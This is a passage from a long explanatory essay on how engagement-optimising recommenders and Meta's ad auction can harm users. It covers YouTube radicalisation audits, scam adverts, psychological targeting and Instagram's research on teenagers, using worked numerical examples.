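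That check can't show whether people who ignore the surveys feel differently from those who respond. The surveys also don't cover the evening as a whole, and someone can be satisfied with each of forty videos but regret watching so many. Kuaishou's survey appears during the video, once the viewer has watched seven seconds or half of it, which is a poor time to ask about regret.

More recently, YouTube has deployed a ranking system that tries to look further ahead. Many platforms still add up predicted actions using weights that the company sets. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, instead train a model to estimate how much future reward a click on each video would bring, compared with the viewer leaving the page without clicking. YouTube then orders the videos by

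[P(click) / (P(click) + P(leave))] × extra future reward

This is reinforcement learning, so at least one very large platform uses the kind of forward-looking recommender that De Pasquale and colleagues described as largely experimental. Wu and colleagues call the goal "long-term user satisfaction", but the system maximises whatever rewards YouTube gives it. If those rewards are mostly viewing time, it will optimise for future viewing time.

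### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a company could misread its viewers even if it cared only about their happiness. They imagine a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping somebody would take the bowl away.

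In their model, each viewer has two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the current video, and with probability p it likes the video enough to start another automatically. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to go on. It gets an average value of v from each video until it has had enough, which happens with probability 1 − q after each one, and further videos are then worth nothing to it. Every video also costs W, the value of whatever else the person could have done with the time. On average:

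videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the videos the reflective self wants, and the second covers those the person watches only because the impulsive self keeps going. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. The reflective self also decides whether to visit, and stays away if it expects the net value to be negative.

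Suppose W is 1, v is 1.5, p is 0.5 and q is 0.9, so the viewer wants ten videos on average. The company then tries two changes. One raises p to 0.8, and the other holds the reflective self's interest for three more videos.

| | Videos wanted | Unwanted extra videos | Total watched | Net value to the viewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 × 0.5 − 1 = **4** |
| More moreish feed | 10 | 4 | 14 | 10 × 0.5 − 4 = **1** |
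| More interesting feed | 13 | 1 | 14 | 13 × 0.5 − 1 = **5.5** |

Both changes increase viewing by 27 percent, so an A/B test based on viewing time can't distinguish them. Yet one removes three quarters of the viewer's net value and the other increases it by more than a third. If the company keeps making the original feed more moreish, viewing climbs to 15 videos, where the net value is zero. If the feed becomes any more moreish than that, the viewer quits. The company would see engagement rise steadily and then collapse without warning.

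Engagement and welfare rise together when people watch more because the videos are worth more to the reflective self. They can also rise together, up to a point, when videos become both more moreish and more valuable. Suppose that v is now 1.3 + 0.4p, so that moreish videos are also somewhat better. As p rises from 0 to 0.5 to 0.8, the number of videos watched rises from 10 to 11 to 14, while the net value goes from 3 to 4 to 2.2. Increasing engagement therefore helps the viewer until p reaches 0.5 and harms them after that. Engagement and welfare can diverge even for a viewer with no impulsive self, since twenty videos worth 1.1 each have a lower net value than ten worth 1.5 each.

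The model includes no profit motive, so viewers' regret is not by itself evidence that a company set out to exploit them. It assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the ones that count and that people know roughly how much a visit will be worth to them. It leaves out how past use can create a craving for more. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that companies use even small amounts of other data to work out which kind of content they have. They thank Goodrow in the published version, so YouTube's engineers seem to have taken an interest.

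### Do YouTube's recommendations radicalise viewers?

Critics have argued that YouTube's watch-time target led it to recommend extreme videos. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the New York Times that after she watched videos of Donald Trump's rallies, YouTube began suggesting white supremacist ones. She suspected that the system recommended increasingly extreme videos because they kept people watching longer. Guillaume Chaslot, who had worked on the recommendations before leaving Google in 2013, was already calling for YouTube to release data to researchers.

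Manoel Horta Ribeiro and co-authors produced some of the strongest early evidence by analysing more than 72 million comments. They found that people who commented on milder right-wing channels often moved on to more extreme ones. But comments can't show why people moved, and the recommendations the team collected weren't personalised.

Volunteers for Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets Report* flagged 3,362 videos they regretted watching between July 2020 and May 2021, and 71 percent of the reports concerned videos that YouTube had recommended. That figure does little to show that recommended videos cause more regret than others, because YouTube said in 2017 that recommendations accounted for 70 percent of all watch time. The volunteers had also chosen to join a project about regrettable videos.

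Better tests needed records of what ordinary people watch. Homa Hosseinmardi and co-authors examined the web browsing of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019. Viewers of far-right videos were a small and stable share of those who watched news on YouTube, and they tended to read similar material elsewhere on the web. The researchers found no evidence that recommendations systematically led people to far-right videos. But the browsing records covered only desktop computers and did not show which videos YouTube recommended.

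Annie Chen and co-authors recorded both what people watched on YouTube and what it recommended to them, using a browser extension that 1,181 Americans installed in 2020. Most of the time spent watching extremist channels came from a small group, mostly people who already scored high on racial and gender resentment. They usually subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites. YouTube rarely recommended these channels to anyone who didn't subscribe.

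Neither study could show what the same person would have watched without recommendations. A later experiment got closer by using automated accounts modelled on real people, drawn from the browsing of 87,988 users between October 2021 and December 2022. Several accounts first watched the same videos as one real user, so that YouTube would treat them alike. One account then kept copying that person, while the others followed the recommendations according to fixed rules. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan content than the real person, and the difference was largest for the heaviest consumers of partisan videos.

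Other audits are less reassuring. Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* describes a study in which real users clicked through recommendations according to set rules. Few reached extreme content, but the recommendations became slightly narrower and drifted a little to the right. Muhammad Haroon and co-authors ran 100,000 automated accounts and found that conspiracy, alt-right and similar channels never made up more than about 2.5 percent of recommendations, but more than a third of the accounts came across at least one.

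Exposure may not change people's views much, either. Naijia Liu and co-authors built an imitation of YouTube and gave nearly 9,000 people balanced or slanted recommendations in four experiments. The slanted recommendations had little effect on people's policy views, though the experiments were too short to rule out a gradual change over months.

This is good evidence that since 2019 YouTube's recommendations have not turned ordinary viewers into extremists in large numbers. It is much weaker evidence about the years when critics first made the accusation, because almost all the studies that recorded recommendations took place after YouTube began demoting borderline videos. The critics may have been right about a system that no longer exists, but only YouTube has the records to check this. The audits also don't clear YouTube of recommending extremist channels to their existing audiences.

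### Whether better targets pay

Aiming at satisfaction can be profitable when it also increases use. Li and colleagues tested their survey-based system for seven days in two parts of Kuaishou's short-video app. The measure of satisfied answers rose by 0.9 percent in one part and 0.5 percent in the other, and watch time rose by about half a percent in both. A seven-day measure of retention rose by 0.04 percent. Kuaishou kept the system, but it didn't have to give up watch time to improve satisfaction. The model still learned mostly from behaviour, supplemented by the survey answers.

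The case is harder when the two conflict. In the example above, a company that replaced the moreish feed with the original would lose three of every 14 views. If it earned the same amount from each view, it would need 27 percent more visits to make up the difference. Nobody has published evidence on whether YouTube viewers who leave with a net value of 4 instead of 1 would come back that much more often. The retention gain at Kuaishou was hundreds of times smaller, but so was the change in satisfaction.

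In this model, people leave only when the net value falls below zero, although companies often say that unhappy users would leave. A viewer who gets a value of 1 where they could have had 4 keeps coming back, so a company that tracks only departures will miss the problem. The timing of people's visits might reveal more. *System-2 Recommenders* (2024) proposes a method that assumes the pull of a tempting video fades quickly, while a valuable one has a lasting effect on how likely people are to return. If so, a company could work out from return visits which videos people valued. The method worked on simulated data, but real people may also return out of habit.

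Netflix has a stronger reason to solve this problem because its subscribers pay the same however much they watch. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026), which describes methods developed at Netflix, warns that aiming for immediate interactions can damage retention. Yet Netflix doesn't maximise retention alone. According to thenote.app's *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, a summary of a company post, doing so also has drawbacks, and the company uses substitute rewards built from various user actions. A subscription service therefore still has to infer from behaviour what people value.

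A company could also let people say what they want. YouTube has a "Not interested" button, but *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) surveyed 300 American users and found that 44 percent didn't know it existed. Most of those who knew about it had used it, and they rated its effectiveness 3.4 out of 5.

*CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes a more flexible method, which lets people type requests such as "I want to see respectful posts with a different perspective than mine". A language model scores in advance how well many items would suit many possible requests, and a smaller model is trained to predict those scores fast enough for a live feed. The recommender then adds this prediction to its usual engagement score, with a weight that the company or the user can set. In a study of 19 people who used the film site Letterboxd, the method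 gave them a greater sense of control and more satisfaction. The study found no loss of engagement, but with so few people it could have missed a substantial one. The results also may not apply to social media feeds, because people choose a film more deliberately than they scroll.

### A campaign against late-night viewing that increased it

One of China's largest short-video platforms, where people spend about 1.8 hours a day, tried to get late-night users to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short, friendly videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a week in spring 2022, the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10 percent of users, until one appeared in each user's feed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

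During the campaign, the treated users' late-night use rose by 14.75 percent and their overall use by 2.18 percent. Use stayed higher for weeks after the platform stopped promoting the videos.

The researchers attribute this to the campaign retraining the recommender. The system had been showing some people few celebrity videos, so it had little data on whether they liked them. The reminders provided that data. People responded to the celebrities, so the system recommended more celebrity entertainment and continued to do so after the campaign ended.

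The effect sizes make this more plausible than the idea that the reminders themselves kept people up. Only 18.5 percent of the treated group received a reminder, compared with 2.3 percent of the control group. If the 2.18 percent is an average over everyone in the treated group, the people who saw a reminder because of the campaign must have increased their use by roughly 13 percent. An increase that large would be surprising from one clip of under thirty seconds unless the rest of the feed changed too.

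Luo and colleagues regard the result partly as a correction, because the system had misjudged what people liked and now matched them with better videos. Kleinberg and colleagues' model allows another reading, in which the new videos were just harder to stop watching. The usage figures are consistent with both, but the campaign was meant to improve sleep and instead led to extra viewing at three in the morning. To avoid this, a platform could keep people's reactions to such a campaign out of the recommender's training data. It would also need to keep measuring use for weeks afterwards, since the campaign would have looked successful if judged only by how many people saw the reminders.

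## Meta's advertising system, psychological targeting and scam adverts

Like the feed's ranking, the software that places adverts on Facebook and Instagram predicts what each user will do, but it also takes into account how much advertisers will pay for that behaviour. Its best-documented harm is ordinary fraud, although critics have worried for years that it lets advertisers exploit people's personalities. In November 2025, Reuters reported that Meta had expected to earn about a tenth of its 2024 revenue from adverts for scams and banned goods. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* collects this article and its follow-ups, which draw on four years of internal documents.

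### How the auction works

An advertiser on Facebook or Instagram chooses a goal, such as purchases or visits to a website, along with an audience and a budget. When someone in that audience scrolls towards an advert slot, Meta compares the adverts that could fill it, and the highest bidder doesn't necessarily win. Nagaraj Rao and Korolova (2023), in *Discrimination through Image Selection by Job Advertisers on Facebook*, give the formula that the company has made public:

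total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The bid is the amount offered for the action the advertiser wants, and Meta's software usually sets it for the advertiser. The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that a particular user will take that action. Meta's *Bidding overview*, a guide for developers, calls the combination of the two an "effective bid". Another model assesses ad quality using the advert's words and pictures and user feedback, such as hiding the advert.

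Here is an invented auction for one user, with amounts per thousand showings to keep the numbers readable:

| Advert | Bid per action | Predicted actions | Bid × actions | Quality | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running shoes | $20 | 0.5 | $10 | +$2 | **$12** |
| Language course | $5 | 1.6 | $8 | +$3 | **$11** |
| Fake investment scheme | $40 | 0.2 | $8 | −$2 | **$6** |

The shoe advert wins the auction, although the fraudster bid twice as much per action. *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (2019) quotes Facebook telling advertisers that "we subsidize relevant ads in auctions". This subsidy probably helps users when the advert is for shoes, but the largest part of "relevance" is a prediction of how the user will respond, and people also respond to things that hurt them.

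### How one click brings more scam adverts

Suppose the same user taps on an investment advert out of curiosity and leaves without paying. *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) explains that Meta's models weigh a person's past clicks, views and purchases against the advert they are scoring. If people who clicked on one such advert have tended to respond to others, the predicted rate for this user rises, say from 0.2 to 0.5 per thousand. The scheme's total value is now 40 × 0.5 − 2 = $18, so it outranks the shoe advert. Other investment scams get a similar boost, so the user sees more of them and has more chances to click, and each click strengthens the prediction.

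This could happen without anyone targeting gullible people. The fraudster may have asked only for adults in Britain who would fill in a form, and the model doesn't need a category for scams or victims. In its training data, somebody who keeps falling for fake investments looks like a good customer. Meta's staff noted in the leaked documents that users who click on scam adverts are likely to see more of them. *Leaked Meta documents predicted 10% of its revenue came from scam ads* (2025), from the British consumer group Which?, warned readers that a single click could have this effect.

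Better prediction makes honest adverts more useful, but it also strengthens the loop. Meta (2025) credited a new advertising model with 5 percent more conversions on Instagram and 3 percent more on Facebook's feed in one quarter. A conversion is whatever action the advertiser wanted, so a payment to a fake shop can count as one.

*Discrimination through optimization* (2019) showed that the delivery of Facebook adverts could sort people in ways no advertiser had requested. Nagaraj Rao and Korolova cite a legal complaint about an employer in North Carolina whose advert for truck drivers reached an audience that was only 5 percent female. In 2022 Meta settled with the US Department of Justice over housing adverts and agreed to build a system to correct skewed delivery. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues,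 2023) describes how the system compares the people who have seen a housing advert with those who were eligible to see it, and adjusts the bid to narrow the gap. Meta deployed it for all its American users, so the company can evidently alter the auction for a purpose other than revenue when under government pressure.

### Adverts matched to personality

Unlike the auction, which finds responsive people without a theory of why they respond, psychological targeting starts from a theory, usually that people with different personalities, such as extraverts and introverts, want to hear different things. *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Sandra Matz and co-authors, 2017) provides the best-known evidence. In its three advertising campaigns, which reached more than 3.5 million people, adverts matched to people's extraversion or openness to experience brought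 up to 40 percent more clicks and up to 50 percent more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones.

Researchers could target adverts by personality without detailed profiles, because Facebook let them aim at people who had "liked" a single page or topic associated with a personality type. Their campaign for an online beauty shop reached more than 3 million British women, of whom over 10,000 clicked and 390 bought something, according to *One Facebook 'like' is all it takes to target adverts, academics find*. Adverts matched to the women's personality type produced 54 percent more sales than mismatched ones. If the two groups were the same size, that means about 236 purchases against 154, a difference of roughly 80 among 3 million women. It is typical of online advertising for a large relative increase to amount to few extra sales.

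Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that the groups who saw each advert might not have been comparable. The researchers chose the audience for each advert, but Facebook's algorithm chose who within that audience saw it. Suppose a fifth of an audience are keen shoppers who buy at a rate of 4 per 10,000 whichever advert they see, and everyone else buys at a rate of 1 per 10,000. An advert shown to a typical mix of this audience sells 1.6 items per 10,000 people. If the algorithm shows the other advert to a group in which half are keen shoppers, it sells 2.5 per 10,000, or 56 percent more, even though the two adverts are equally persuasive.

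In their *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and co-authors conceded that such algorithms can threaten the validity of field studies, but thought the algorithms were unlikely to explain this pattern of results. Their argument is reasonable, because the algorithm would have had to favour the matched adverts repeatedly, for different personalities and products. But it could also have magnified a real difference. If matched adverts got slightly more clicks at first, the algorithm may have learned faster who would respond to them. Psychological targeting would then still have some effect, though perhaps well below 50 percent.

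*The A-B Test Deception*, a later paper, strengthens the objection by showing that advertising platforms deliver each advert in a test to its own optimised mix of users, so the comparison is not a proper experiment. The American Marketing Association's summary of the research, *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025), advises advertisers to keep using these tests if they only want to know which advert will do best on the same platform. Those advertisers don't need to know whether a sale came from a better message or a better-chosen audience, but anyone investigating whether the message exploited a weakness does.

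### Cambridge Analytica and the insecure teenagers

Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, made psychological targeting famous. It obtained data that a researcher had collected through a Facebook personality quiz, which also took information about the friends of everyone who installed it. Facebook estimated that this affected up to 87 million people. The consultancy built psychological profiles of American voters, and its chief executive, Alexander Nix, boasted of swaying them by appealing to their vulnerabilities. It worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and closed in 2018 after the press reported how it had obtained the data.

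Nobody has produced good evidence that the profiling worked. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* refers to the company's "ostensible success", and no controlled test of its adverts is known. A British parliamentary committee condemned targeting that plays on "the fears and the prejudices of people", but didn't show that it had changed votes. In 2020 Britain's Information Commissioner reported that the company had mostly used well-known techniques and that some of its own staff doubted their accuracy. She also found that the company had made only initial enquiries about work on the Brexit referendum, whereas *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* lists it as part of the Vote Leave campaign. Taking people's data without their knowledge was wrong whether or not the adverts worked. Even on Matz and co-authors' figures, matching adverts to personality brings only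 a few dozen extra purchases per million people, a much smaller effect than Nix claimed.

A document about teenagers is more troubling in one respect, because it came from Facebook itself. In May 2017, the newspaper The Australian reported that Facebook staff had written a presentation for a large bank about young people in Australia and New Zealand, some as young as 14. According to the newspaper, they said the company could work out when these users felt "insecure", "worthless" or in need of "a confidence boost". Facebook called the report misleading and said that it offered no tools for targeting people by their emotional state, that the data was anonymous and aggregated, and that nobody had used the analysis to target adverts. It admitted that the research had not gone through its internal review process.

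Facebook had set up that process after its emotion experiment to catch projects like this one. No evidence has emerged that the bank bought adverts on this basis. But an emotional targeting tool may be unnecessary if a model trained on behaviour can learn, without labelling anyone as insecure, that certain people buy certain things late on a bad evening.

### Adverts written by language models

Writing a separate advert for every personality type used to cost too much to be worthwhile. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports studies, with 1,788 participants in total, in which ChatGPT wrote the personalised messages. These were more influential than ChatGPT's unpersonalised messages.

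Other tests have found no clear benefit from targeting. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* compared political messages of about 200 words that a model wrote using the reader's real attributes, somebody else's attributes, or no attributes. The messages changed people's minds, but the study detected no statistically significant advantage for correctly targeted messages over the best untargeted message. Including false attributes separates the effect of knowing the reader from the effect of simply writing about somebody.

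Conversation may make personal data more useful for persuasion. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, a 2025 study of online debates, found that the model was about as persuasive as a human opponent when it had no information about the other person. When it had a few facts, such as the person's age and political party, the odds of that person agreeing more with its side were 81 percent higher than with a human opponent. Yet Kobi Hackenburg and co-authors, who tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in a study published that December, found that training and prompting a model to persuade mattered more than personalisation. Participants in both studies had agreed to read or debate, unlike people scrolling past adverts, so the results may be more relevant to chatbots, some of which now carry adverts.

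Warnings about targeting don't seem to help much. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) tested a pop-up that told people when a political advert matched their personality, and the matched adverts were still more persuasive. Like Klenk's Zaire, people could apparently know about the targeting and still respond to it.

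Meta already offers advertisers a cheaper alternative to personality tests, with software that writes variants of an advert and finds which works best. When Jeff Horwitz of Reuters placed a test advert promising returns of 10 percent a week, the software suggested ten AI-generated variants, including one that began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" It offered to run them all and shift his money to whichever performed best. He declined, partly because some of the claims were false. His original advert still ran and appeared in the feeds of more than 20,000 people.

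### What Meta's staff knew about scam adverts

In late 2024, Meta's staff projected that 10.1 percent of that year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams, illegal gambling and other banned products. They estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam adverts a day, those with clear signs of fraud, and that these earned the company about $7 billion a year. That works out at four or five such adverts per user per day, each earning roughly an eighth of a cent.

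Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the documents gave "a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". He called the 10.1 percent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it counted many legitimate adverts, but declined to give a better one. He also said that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025. The fall in reports is encouraging, but reports can also fall because users give up when Meta doesn't act on them. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company was ignoring or wrongly rejecting 96 percent of valid reports about scammers' messages.

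Meta banned an advertiser only if its software was at least 95 percent certain of fraud. A threshold like this implies a view about which mistakes are worse. If banning an honest advertiser costs L and keeping a fraudulent one costs H, a ban is worthwhile when

p × H > (1 − p) × L

where p is the probability of fraud. Setting p at 0.95 makes sense only if L is 19 times H. Of 100 advertisers that the software rated 90 percent likely to be frauds, about 90 would really be frauds if the ratings were accurate, and none would face a ban. The threshold would be easier to defend if banning were the only option, but Meta could also have paused these adverts while it checked who was behind them. For its biggest spenders it was more lenient still, and some collected more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts.

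### Charging suspected fraudsters more

Meta's answer for advertisers below the threshold was the "penalty bid", which makes a suspected fraudster pay more to win an auction. In the invented auction, the scheme is worth $20 per thousand showings to the fraudster once the user has clicked. Assume that the winner pays the lowest price that would still have won, and that the penalty comes off the scheme's total value:

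| Penalty | Winner | Meta earns per thousand showings |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fake scheme | $14 |
| $3 | Fake scheme | $17 |
| $8 | Running shoes | $9 |

Meta earns more from a small penalty, which leaves this user's feed unchanged, but a penalty large enough to protect the user costs it money. Penalties also protect the people most likely to be taken in last, because they first remove scam adverts from the auctions that fraudsters were only just winning, which tend to be for people unlikely to respond.

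Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue. If so, the penalties were large enough to drive out some scams, and Meta didn't introduce them just to make money. But the company still kept the extra money paid by the fraudsters who stayed, which ultimately came from their victims.

### Limits on what enforcement could cost

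In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not cost Meta more than 0.15 percent of its revenue, according to a February document. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the team's manager wrote. The limit came to about $135 million, including revenue lost from honest adverts blocked by mistake. Meta was earning $3.5 billion over six months from the scam adverts that carried the most legal risk, so the team could have removed less than 4 percent of them by value. Stone said that the 0.15 percent figure came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit.

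Staff also compared the revenue with possible penalties. They expected fines of up to $1 billion, and wrote that the $3.5 billion almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". According to the same document, leadership decided to act only when regulation was imminent, though Stone denied that this was company policy. After a meeting with Zuckerberg in October 2024, executives set targets to limit scams and other banned adverts to 7.3 percent of revenue by the end of 2025, 6 percent by the end of 2026 and 5.8 percent in 2027.

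Identity checks for every advertiser, which Google had begun introducing in 2020, were a more effective remedy available to Meta. Staff estimated that they would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8 percent of revenue as some advertisers disappeared. Stone said that verification was "not a silver bullet" and that 70 percent of Meta's revenue already came from advertisers it considered verified. Taiwan made verification compulsory and threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam advert. Meta complied after staff calculated that defying the law would cost more than all of its profits there. In Meta's tests, checks like these immediately cut scam adverts by as much as 29 percent. But the auction then sent many of the blocked adverts to users in other countries, and one analyst observed that the harm would move there along with the revenue.

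Meta's record with Chinese advertisers is the nearest thing to an experiment on enforcement, and it suggests that the company could halve the share of revenue it earned from scams and other banned adverts when it tried. In 2024, such adverts brought in about 19 percent of Meta's revenue from Chinese advertisers. A special team cut this to 9 percent in half a year. Meta disbanded the team after what one document called a "follow-up from Zuck", and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16 percent. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere.

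Outsiders had little chance of learning this. Japanese regulators used Meta's public library of adverts to check for scams, so in 2024 staff repeated the searches they thought the regulators were making and deleted the fraudulent adverts they found. They wrote that they wanted such material to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Stone replied that this also removed the adverts from Facebook and Instagram. That is true and helped some users, but it also made the library a much less reliable guide to the scam adverts that remained.

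### The European findings of December 2026

On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary view that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, which requires yearly risk assessments. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) states that users in the European Union had seen millions of deceptive adverts billions of times. The Commission accused Meta of failing to properly assess familiar tactics, such as AI-generated videos of public figures recommending investments, and of failing to detect fake accounts that posted scam adverts in bulk.

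Meta had identified the risk in each of its first four yearly assessments, and it "remained largely unchanged" throughout. This is hard to reconcile with Meta's statement that user reports fell steeply. Both could be true if scams fell outside Europe or if Europeans found it hard to report them, and the Commission did find the reporting tools inadequate. Either way, requiring yearly assessments was not enough to make Meta solve the problem.

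The Commission suggested remedies including advertiser verification, better reporting tools and sharing warnings with banks. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026), and can contest them before any final decision. The maximum fine is 6 percent of worldwide turnover, which would be $9.9 billion on Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. That is about ten times the penalties its staff had expected and more than a year's income from the higher-risk scam adverts.

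### A price on harm, and how fraud differs from manipulation

Meta's staff estimated the revenue from scam adverts, the cost of a remedy and the likely fines, and proposed how much the company should be willing to lose. In the disputes over Facebook's ranking and YouTube's recommendations, nobody could say how much money the harmful part brought in. Victims' losses mattered to Meta's calculation mainly where the company might have to pay them. One analysis estimated that possible European and British laws making Meta liable for its users' losses could cost it up to $9.3 billion, though the reporting does not specify whether that figure is annual or total. Such laws would affect the calculation far more than a $1 billion fine.

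Fraud is also a simpler accusation than manipulation. It means lying to people to get their money, it is a crime almost everywhere, and no company claims that the victims are getting what they want. A fake investment advert is manipulative on nearly any definition, but the fraudster does the manipulating, while Meta supplies the audience and takes a share. Meta's own conduct is closer to the recklessness Marcia Baron describes, because its staff knew what the system was delivering and to whom.

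Meta's advertising business has been growing so fast that the company could give up the whole 10.1 percent and still take in more a year later, and the documents don't show that it needs the money. The auction would work the same way without the scams. Rules against fraud don't cover truthful adverts that exploit people, such as those for the high-interest loans that worry Susser and colleagues. This is one reason lawmakers have proposed limits on profiling.

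## Instagram and teenagers: the evidence of harm

Meta could estimate how much it earned from scam adverts because it bills for each one, but there is no similar record of a 14-year-old feeling slightly worse about herself every month. To find out whether Instagram is responsible, researchers have to ask teenagers how they feel or compare groups that differ in little except their use of social media. Meta has done both since 2018, but the public knows most of the results only through leaks and lawsuits.

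Teenagers are valuable to Meta. *Plaintiffs' Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a court filing by American school districts suing Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat, quotes an internal estimate that someone who joined Facebook at 13 was worth about $350 over their time as a user, more than anyone who joined later in their teens. It also quotes Adam Mosseri, who now runs Instagram, as saying Zuckerberg was suggesting "teen time spent" as the top goal for 2017. The filing is one side's case, and Meta says the districts cherry-picked their quotations.

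### One in three of whom?

The Wall Street Journal (2021) published a 2019 slide from Frances Haugen's documents that read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." This became the best-known statistic about Instagram, but most people who repeated it applied it to all teen girls, when it covered only those who reported body image issues.

The survey covered Instagram users aged 13 and over in six countries. Each person got six randomly chosen yes-or-no questions about bad experiences in the past 30 days, on Instagram or elsewhere. Anyone who said yes answered further questions about one of those experiences, including whether Instagram had made it better or worse. Fewer than 150 teenage girls answered the questions about body image, according to Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, a copy of the slides that the company released with its comments.

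Raychoudhury (2021) reported for the company, in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, that about a third of those girls said Instagram made things worse, 22 percent said it made them better and 45.5 percent said it made no difference. So the one-in-three figure applies only to girls who already had a problem with body image. Even if the 150 had been a random sample, the margin of error would have been about 7.5 percentage points either way.

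Raychoudhury, then the company's head of research, added that on the other 11 issues in the survey, more girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Among lonely girls, 51 percent said it made things better and 13 percent said worse. But these answers come from the same small, unrepresentative survey, so anyone who considers it too weak to show that Instagram damages girls' body image cannot use it to show that Instagram relieves their loneliness.

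The leaked figures on suicidal thoughts are even less reliable. They came from a second study, which combined discussions with 40 teenagers, recruited because they were struggling, and a survey of about 2,600 in Britain and the United States. The Journal reported that among teenagers with suicidal thoughts, 13 percent of the British and 6 percent of the Americans traced them to Instagram. Facebook later explained that its staff had left out everyone who had problems but said that none of them started on Instagram, which roughly doubled the percentages. Sixteen respondents, or 0.6 percent of everyone surveyed, said their suicidal thoughts began there. With millions of teenagers on Instagram, that could still be a great many people, but sixteen answers are too few for a useful estimate.

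A later survey provides stronger evidence because its percentages refer to everyone in each group. In February 2021 the company asked 50,590 people in ten countries about their appearance and Instagram. According to Fairplay's *Research on Instagram and Teens*, 37 percent of teenage girls said they often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies, compared with 26 percent of all users. Among all users, 23 percent said they often or always saw posts that made them feel better. The survey still relies on people's beliefs about what caused their feelings.

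### Unwanted experiences and loss of control

Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who returned to advise Instagram on wellbeing, led a survey that asked more than 200,000 users about specific events. *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) reports that 13 percent of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in the past week, and 28 percent had witnessed bullying.

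A teenager can answer these questions without judging how Instagram affects her mood. Béjar's results are therefore better evidence than the body-image slides, though of a different harm. Haidt and Rausch call the events covered by his questions direct harms and say that, as far as they know, no researcher disputes that millions of adolescents experience them. Researchers mostly disagree about indirect harms, such as depression and anxiety.

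Meta also studied what it called "problematic use". To count, people had to report both guilt about their use or a loss of control over it and damage to their sleep, relationships, parenting or productivity, each "very often" or "all the time". In a 2018 survey of 20,000 American Facebook users, staff classed 3.1 percent as severe cases and 55 percent as mild ones. The next year they revised the questions, surveyed 42,000 people in several countries and got 12.5 percent. The surveys differ too much to show whether problematic use rose. Meta published the 3.1 percent, calling it an upper bound, but according to the school districts' filing it never published the 12.5 percent.

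### Project Mercury

In late 2019 Meta's researchers designed an experiment, Project Mercury, to test whether Facebook and Instagram affected their users, which none of these surveys could show. Working with the survey firm Nielsen, they planned to ask randomly chosen people to stop using both apps for a month, and to compare them with people who kept using them. They would collect data from surveys, the apps' logs and people's phones. The researchers thought the project was much better than the outside research.

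In pilot tests, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then stopped the project. The public learned about it in November 2025, when the districts' lawyers filed a less redacted version of their brief.

Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company ended the study because its method was flawed, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). Stone wrote on social media, according to Morris's *Allegations against Meta*, that people who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it, and that this shows nothing about the effect of using it. He said the researchers had hoped to overcome such "expectation effects" and were disappointed when they failed.

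The objection is serious because people who quit Facebook know they have quit, so a study can't hide the treatment the way a drug trial can with a dummy pill. But people may think Facebook is bad for them because they have noticed how it makes them feel. The researchers could have asked participants beforehand what they expected, then checked whether those who expected no change also improved. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, asked colleagues whether they could really attribute the whole effect to "media conditioning/perception". Another employee worried that if the results leaked, Meta would look like a tobacco company that knew cigarettes were harmful and kept quiet.

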